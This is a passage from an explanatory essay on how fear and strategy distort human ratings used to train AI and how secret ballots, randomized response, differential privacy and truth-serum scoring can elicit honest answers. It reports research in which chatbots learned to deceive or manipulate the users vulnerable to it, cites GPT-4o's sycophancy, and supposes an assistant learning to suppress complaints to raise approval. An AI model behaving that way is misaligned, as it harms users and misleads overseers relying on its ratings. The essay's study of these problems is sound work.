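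Participants sacrificed very little money, because they received only 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Turning down 3 dollars therefore lost them at most 15 cents. The design also makes it hard to tell what caused the change. The researchers showed the training group a picture of a webcam to remind them that an AI system was learning from them, but the control group never saw this picture. Some people may therefore have become stricter because they felt watched, not because they wanted to teach the AI.

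Later experiments helped explain the motive. In the 2024 study, people who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a second session, after the researchers told them that the training was over, which suggests that rejecting them had become a habit. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants learned that the AI would respond to their own proposals in a later session. A calculating player would have accepted low offers, to take the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers too. Participants rejected them instead, so they were probably acting on intuition. Kool, one of the researchers, had already cautioned that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

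Telling people about AI training doesn't always change what they do. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let an AI system learn from them but chose not to read how it would use their data. They behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected unfair offers more often. People who choose to read such notices may already care more about fairness, so the explanation may not have caused the whole difference. Either way, a developer that discloses its use of data could collect a mixture of both kinds of behaviour, with no way to separate them.

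Nobody in these experiments had anything to fear, and being told about the training made people harder to please. The experiments therefore support the general claim that people's behaviour depends on what they think will happen to the data, but they don't show that watched people flatter. How people change their behaviour probably depends on what they want and what they risk, and some want to do harm. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its launch because Twitter users had deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages.

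Raters can also misreport to gain influence. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary preference training combines people's choices much as a voting rule does, so a rater can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a simpler method that averages the preferences of a majority and a minority. Even when both sides answered honestly, the minority won less than its share of disputed cases. When both answered strategically, the majority won every disputed case whenever there was a stable outcome. The developer receives ratings that don't match people's preferences whether raters exaggerate those preferences to gain influence or hide them out of fear.

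At work, people may hide how much they rely on AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants learned that a member of the research team would review how they used AI advice. When the advice differed from their first answer, they took it 72% of the time, compared with 79% in the control group. They also got fewer answers right, although both groups were paid the same way for correct answers. A developer that learned from their choices would underrate the advice. If a company's managers are promoting an AI tool, staff might instead praise it even if they find it useless, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they do.

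### Censored text in training data

Before anyone rates its answers, a chatbot learns from a huge amount of text, some of it written by people who are afraid to write what they think. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes how censors delete posts and ban accounts, people hold back for fear of punishment, and governments publish propaganda and pay people to pose as ordinary supporters. The effect on training text is likely to be largest in languages spoken mainly under one government. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia.

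These processes can produce text that looks the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts about a new law, the share in favour rose to 70% when 300 critics posted praise. If those critics go silent instead and the government adds 300 favourable posts, the share is again 70%. A language model trained on either set would learn that support is the usual view, and a developer could not tell from the totals whether frightened citizens or paid writers had produced the extra praise. Removing the government's posts would lower the share in the second set to 57%, but the share in the first set would stay at 70% because it contains no government posts.

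Yang compares two online encyclopedias to show the scale of the imbalance. Baidu Baike, China's government-backed alternative to Wikipedia, has more than 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia has 1.3 million. A developer who used every entry from both would take about 95% of them from Baidu Baike. The share of slanted text would be much lower, because most encyclopedia entries have nothing to do with politics.

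Yang also reports that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese than in English why he was a great leader. The question invites praise in either language, and Yang doesn't say how large the difference was. The comparison suggests that the language of the training text affects political answers, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from people hiding their views, because deleted criticism, propaganda and sincere admiration for Mao would also increase the praise in Chinese.

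Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data won't be enough to fix this. More text from the same source would repeat the same gaps, just as more raters repeat the same false ratings. Text from freer places helps, as Yang's work on censorship classifiers showed, but it can't reveal what people in China would have written if they had felt safe.

### How a system could learn to discourage complaints

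Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant and trains it on their ratings. An employee asks what to do about a broken safety guard. The assistant could explain how to file a formal complaint, or it could say the managers probably know and suggest waiting. If employees think managers can see the ratings, some who want the complaint procedure will approve the advice to wait. The reward model then gives that advice a higher score, and training makes the assistant give it more often.

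The same thing could happen even if every rating were sincere. If 600 of 1,000 employees are satisfied and all 1,000 rate the assistant honestly, its approval is 60%. If its answers then persuade 200 of the dissatisfied employees that complaining is pointless, and they stop leaving ratings, approval rises to 75% (600 of 800), although nobody is happier. Training a system to maximise the approval rate would reward such answers, even if no one planned it. The authority simulated by Daymude and colleagues also arrived at suppression through trial and error.

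Over time the effect could feed on itself through a spiral of silence among the staff. The next round of ratings would then contain even less criticism, and managers would see rising approval and falling complaints. Each step in this argument has a different kind of support:

| Step | Demonstrated or inferred? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People act differently when they know that AI will learn from them | Demonstrated | Bargaining games in which nobody risked punishment |
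| Paid raters give the client's view to protect their income | Reported by workers, but not measured | Interviews in Argentina and Venezuela |
| People praise an answer because a ruler or employer can trace the rating | Inferred | Surveys and experiments on political speech |
| Wrong ratings weaken a reward model without obvious warning signs | Demonstrated for random errors | Wu's experiments |
| One-sided errors reverse what the reward model learns | Follows from the formula | Bradley-Terry model |
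| Training on user approval can produce manipulative answers | Demonstrated with simulated users | Experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues |
| The assistant's answers silence people and distort the next ratings | Inferred | Models of self-censorship and cascades |

Experiments published in 2024 by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues come closest to testing the danger. They trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to harmful or deceptive answers, and the chatbots learned to give such answers. Even when only 2% of the simulated users could be manipulated, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. But these users were computer programs with no reason to be afraid, and the researchers did not test whether a chatbot would learn to discourage complaints. Wu cites other research in which language models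 learned through RLHF to mislead the people judging them.

### When people really do like flattery

A chatbot can also learn to flatter users because they sincerely enjoy it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version praised users' ideas too readily and encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's own testers felt that something was slightly off.

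People chatting at home usually have no reason to fear pressing thumbs-down, so preference falsification is unlikely to explain what happened. In the terms of the flood example, more raters privately preferred the flattering answer, and they said so. Making their ratings anonymous would have changed nothing. If users sincerely like flattery, a developer could give their immediate reactions less weight or ask them later whether the advice was good. If fear had caused the flattery, asking again would not help while people still thought they were being watched, because they would have the same reason to give the same answer.

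The two faults can also occur together. An employee might approve a flattering answer partly because it is pleasant to read and partly because a manager can see the rating. If the employee gives the same rating when nobody can trace it to them, they probably just like the answer.

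## How a monitor can obtain honest answers

A monitor that wants the truth can make answers impossible to trace, persuade people that honesty is safe or even profitable, or measure something other than what people say.

### The secret ballot

A secret ballot hides each person's choice but still gives an exact total, provided no one can identify a vote from the ballot paper. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) describes how voters in nineteenth-century Germany often had to get their ballots from the candidates or their agents. In France before 1913, ballots could differ slightly in thickness, colour or size, so election officials could work out how a tenant had voted and tell the landlord. The "Australian ballot", which Australia introduced in 1856, prevents this by listing every choice on a single government-issued paper.

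Chile switched to a single official ballot in May 1958. Until then each party had issued its own ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist one. Asking was especially risky for the *inquilinos*, permanent farm workers who lived on their employer's estate, because they were usually better off than migrant labourers and a landlord could expel them.

Baland and Robinson compared the elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which were close to the landowners, lost 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos were relatively numerous and 16.2 points elsewhere. Baland and Robinson attribute the 14.1-point difference to the landlords' loss of control over votes. Before the reform, municipalities with more inquilinos voted more heavily for the right, but this pattern had disappeared by 1965.

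Other changes could explain part of this. The Christian Democrats, founded in 1957, appealed to rural voters, and the reforms of 1958 also banned some electoral pacts between parties. When Baland and Robinson allowed for different trends in each province, some of their estimates lost statistical significance. The results for 1961, only three years after the reform, were also less conclusive.

Even a well-designed ballot protects people only by mixing their votes with other people's. If all twelve workers who vote at a small polling station choose the opposition, the published count reveals how each of them voted. The ballot also doesn't hide other political activity. Baland and Robinson point out that employers can still see who joins a union or a demonstration, and can threaten those people's jobs.

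### Letting chance protect each answer

An interviewer who visits people at home can't easily bring a ballot box. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed using chance to protect each answer instead. In one version of the method, the respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It selects the statement "I oppose the government" with probability 0.75 and "I do not oppose the government" otherwise. The respondent then says whether the selected statement is true, without revealing which one it is.

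Suppose that 60% of people oppose the government. Three-quarters of them will say yes because they get the first statement, and a quarter of the supporters will say yes because they get the second:

share who say yes = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

The monitor knows how the spinner works but not where it landed, so it can recover the total without knowing what any one answer meant:

estimated opposition = (0.55 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.6

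This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the standard error is about 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 for honest direct answers. The table shows results for other settings of the spinner.

| Chance of getting the sensitive statement | Standard error with 1,000 people | Chance that someone who says yes is an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a direct question) | 1.5 points | 100% |
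| 90% | 2.0 points | 93% |
| 75% | 3.1 points | 82% |
| 60% | 7.9 points | 69% |
| 50% | No estimate possible | 60% |

The extra noise is often worth accepting, because it shrinks as the sample grows and the error from lying does not. If a tenth of opponents lied when asked directly, the survey would find about 54% opposition however many people it reached. Warner compared the methods by mean squared error, which combines both kinds of error. In this example, randomized response at 75% has about a quarter of the direct question's mean squared error, and the direct question is better only if fewer than about 4.5% of opponents would lie.

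The estimate is accurate only if people follow the instructions. At the 75% setting, someone who says yes has an 82% chance of being an opponent, and someone who says no has a 33% chance. A nervous person may therefore say no whatever the spinner shows. If half of the opponents do this, only 32.5% of people say yes, and the estimate falls to 15%. A direct question to which half of the opponents lied would have found 30%, so a method that people don't trust can give a worse estimate than asking them directly. If everyone says no, the formula gives −50%, so the researcher at least knows that something went wrong.

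Randomized response has an advantage over a promise of anonymity, which researchers can't always keep if a court demands their records. With Warner's method, the records never contain a definite answer from anyone.

### Private ratings for AI training

Computer scientists measure this kind of protection with *differential privacy*. It limits how much one person's answer can change the probability of anything the monitor sees:

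P(what the monitor sees if the answer is A) ≤ e^ε × P(the same if the answer is B)

An opponent says yes with probability 0.75 and a supporter with probability 0.25, so a single answer can at most triple the monitor's odds that someone is an opponent. If the odds start at 1.5 to 1 (60%), they can rise to 4.5 to 1 (82%). The natural log of this factor of 3 is ε (epsilon), about 1.1 here, and a smaller ε means more privacy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the same method to the ratings that train chatbots, recording each true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

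In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters privately preferred an answer that criticised the government. If a device on each rater's own computer reversed a quarter of the choices at random, about 55% of the ratings would favour the critical answer. That answer's learned advantage would be +0.20 instead of +0.41, which is too small but in the right direction. When half of those 60 raters hid their preference, the advantage was −0.85. The developer can correct for noise of a known size, but with only 100 raters the corrected share would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 60% from 50%.

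If the rater's own device adds the noise, the developer never sees the true choice. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) shows that randomized response achieves the best possible error rate under this protection. Later processing can't weaken the protection unless it uses the original ratings.

Some recent methods add the noise later, during training. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) modifies a training method in which each comparison pushes the chatbot towards the preferred answer with a strength between 0 and 1. If ε is ln 3, the modified method increases this strength by 0.5 three times in four and reduces it by 1.5 one time in four. The reduction makes the strength negative, so the comparison pushes the chatbot away from the preferred answer. The changes cancel out on average. Jiang and colleagues trained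 models with up to 32 billion parameters this way without a notable loss of quality. But the developer still holds the original choices, so the method protects raters only from people who examine the trained model. It doesn't help a rater who fears the developer or an employer who can demand the data.

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) used answers that interviewers had already collected for the World Values Survey. Noise added after an interview can't correct an answer that a frightened person falsified during it. The paper's results also show that strong privacy makes training less effective. Its best result with randomized response on that survey came at an ε of 16, a privacy setting so weak that the method would almost certainly have left all 1,500 training labels unchanged. On a second set of opinion data, training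 without noise raised the similarity between the model's answers and people's from 0.686 to 0.843. Training with an ε of 1 raised it only to 0.748, a gain about two-fifths as large.

Raters usually make many comparisons, and each one reveals a little more about their views. Two answers that point the same way can raise the monitor's odds of correctly guessing a rater's view ninefold. To keep the total increase to threefold over 20 related answers, the device would have to report the true choice only 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomized response is close to ideal for single ratings but loses much of its accuracy when each person gives many.

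### Promises not to punish

Critics have reason to doubt a monitor's promise to leave them alone, because once they have spoken, the monitor knows who they are and no longer needs their trust. If a broken promise would harm someone 20 times as much as speaking would benefit them, they will speak only if they think there is less than a 5% chance that the monitor will break its word.

In 1956 and 1957 Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Chinese Communist Party under the slogan "Let a hundred flowers bloom". Many intellectuals spoke only after officials pressed them to. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Silence that Preceded China's Great Leap into Famine* describes posters at Beijing University that called for the party to give up power, and others that attacked Mao. In the summer of 1957 Mao ended the campaign and began to punish the critics. The official count of victims is 550,000, and other estimates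 range from one to two million. Many lost their jobs or were sent to labour camps, and some killed themselves.

Scholars disagree about whether Mao had planned this from the start. He later said that the campaign had "enticed the snakes out of their lairs", which suggests a trap, but if the criticism had surprised him, he would also have had reason to present his mistake as a plan. Chong (2019) describes a policy that backfired when the criticism became more hostile than the party had expected. Jenne, in *People ask for criticism, but they only want praise*, notes that the party did not publish Mao's February speech until June, when it added the condition that ideas were correct only if they strengthened socialism and party control. This fits a change of mind, but someone setting a trap would also have withheld the condition until people had spoken.

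A sincere promise that Mao abandoned after a few months would have exposed his critics as much as a false one. Anyone who saw what happened to them had good reason to distrust the next invitation to criticize. When the Great Leap Forward began in 1958, the party had just silenced many of the experts who might have warned against it.

People have more reason to believe a promise if the monitor gives up the means to break it. For example, a company could have an outside body collect complaints and delete the names. This protects people only if the company can't order the outside body to hand over the names. A government can usually order anyone in its territory to do so.

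### Complaints and small protests

Communist governments had other ways to learn about discontent. Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and information* argues that they became especially good at assessing it through the party, the security services and internal journalism, which journalists wrote for officials rather than the public. Dimitrov's *What the Party Wanted to Know* describes citizens' complaints as a "barometer of public opinion" in communist Bulgaria.

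People who would never protest publicly may still sign a complaint about a leaking roof. One protester is unlikely to change the government, but one letter may get the roof repaired, and it doesn't question the ruling party's right to rule. The monitor therefore gets honest information about such problems, but not about whether the writer wants a different government.

People may be able to block complaints about themselves. In 1958 a man named Nikolaenko wrote to a local newspaper in Soviet Central Asia about the postal service, abuses on a pig farm and other problems. The people he complained about, or their friends, put most of the obstacles in his way. Soviet officials ignored many letters and sometimes victimised the writers, although they corrected individual abuses fairly readily.

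The total number of complaints is hard to interpret. It may fall because officials have fixed the problems, because people have become afraid, or because they no longer expect a reply.

A government can also tolerate small protests about narrow economic matters, such as unpaid wages. Protesting takes time and carries some risk, so people who turn up probably have a serious grievance, and the government can buy them off before it spreads. Political scientists who have modelled this for China expect such protests to be most common where discontent is moderate. People in a quiet district may be content, or they may be so angry that the government tolerates no protests, because even a small one could set off a revolt.

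### Paying people to tell the truth

Monitors can also reward honesty. This is difficult with opinions, because nobody can check whether an answer is true. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec devised in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score as the sum of two parts:

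information score = ln(share who gave your answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = the sum over all answers of (actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share))

The average is a geometric mean. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 employees say a plan is bad and 600 say it is good, but everyone had predicted that 25% would say bad and 75% good. The critics' information score is ln(0.40/0.25) = +0.47, and the supporters' is ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction, so the critics end up with +0.42 and the supporters with −0.28.

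The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A critic has slightly more reason than a supporter to think that critics are common, so she expects the others to underestimate them. She therefore expects to score higher by answering honestly. This holds if there are many respondents, they start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and the others answer honestly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses a related scheme to evaluate and train language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use.

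A more basic problem is that a ten-dollar bonus won't persuade employees to answer honestly if they expect to lose their jobs for it. To pay the bonus, the company also has to link each score to a person, which may be what employees fear. An outside body could make the payments, but employees would then have to trust it.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a language model to stop giving in to users. The model answered each true-or-false question several times, and the researchers scored the answers against one another as if they came from different people. When users pressed it, the trained model changed its answer 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Because the answers all came from one model, the researchers could assume shared beliefs more plausibly than with a group of people. The experiment shows that such scores can improve a model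 without correct answers to learn from, but not that they would make frightened raters honest.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Raters who understand how the developer combines their answers may also lie to gain influence, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they prefer by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that a single rater who lies strategically can make one of these methods perform almost arbitrarily badly.

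They also show that making a method strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by misreporting, can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. Such a method must in effect either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, and both can ignore what most raters want. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with ten raters would achieve only a tenth of the best possible average satisfaction. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that the standard method becomes strategyproof in a limiting case where raters can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

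As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which makes lying less useful under some further assumptions. Suppose five raters want a chatbot to criticize the government at levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a ten-point scale. If the last rater exaggerates and says 10, the average rises from 5.2 to 5.4, but the median stays at 5. But if the raters at 5, 6 and 9 all say 2 out of fear, the median falls to 2. A strategyproof method removes the reward for lying to steer the chatbot, but frightened raters lie to avoid a punishment that doesn't depend on how the chatbot turns out.

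### Measuring something other than statements

People's actions sometimes reveal what a survey would miss. *The Political Value of Land* (Baland and Robinson, 2012) argues that a Chilean landowner who could see how workers voted owned their votes along with the land. According to the abstract, as quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, the secret ballot lowered land prices by about 26% in areas where inquilinos were common. This fall indicated what the votes had been worth to landowners without anyone having to ask them. The prices also strengthen the case that the ballot changed how people voted, because the data come from around May 1958, before the political changes of the 1960s. Buyers may have worried about land reform too, but a secret ballot would have increased that worry mainly if landlords had been controlling votes.

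Behaviour can mislead a monitor when people have few choices. A low resignation rate, for example, may not mean that staff are content. The inquilinos would have looked content by that measure, though many stayed because life outside the estate was worse. People may also change their behaviour when they know the monitor is watching it.

Outsiders can measure what officials would misreport, as Western analysts did when they estimated Soviet harvests. Outsiders don't have to please the ruler, but they may have less access, and the people they interview may doubt their independence. In Nicaragua in 1990, for example, respondents seem to have guessed which side each pollster was on.

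### Monitors who prefer good news

Monitors have little reason to collect honest answers when they benefit from false ones. In the debate before Chile introduced the secret ballot, a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that they would keep only two or three seats without the old voting law, and they laughed. Baland and Robinson think that President Carlos Ibáñez, who had campaigned against the traditional parties, probably introduced the secret ballot to upset the existing balance of power.

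A ruler may want to know the truth without letting the public know it. *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* argues, for example, that publishing economic data makes mass protest easier to organise. Publishing the count of a secret ballot carries a similar risk. A randomized survey avoids this risk as long as its results stay secret, but then the public can't check whether the ruler has acted on them. A ruler who holds a competitive election accepts the risk of losing office in return for a result that others will believe.

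Accurate data also don't help a monitor that dismisses them. In May 1989, Poland's leaders had polls showing a large opposition lead, but they counted on undecided voters to reverse it. A manager whose bonus depends on staff approval has a reason to put names on the staff survey, even if the company's owners would learn more from an anonymous one.
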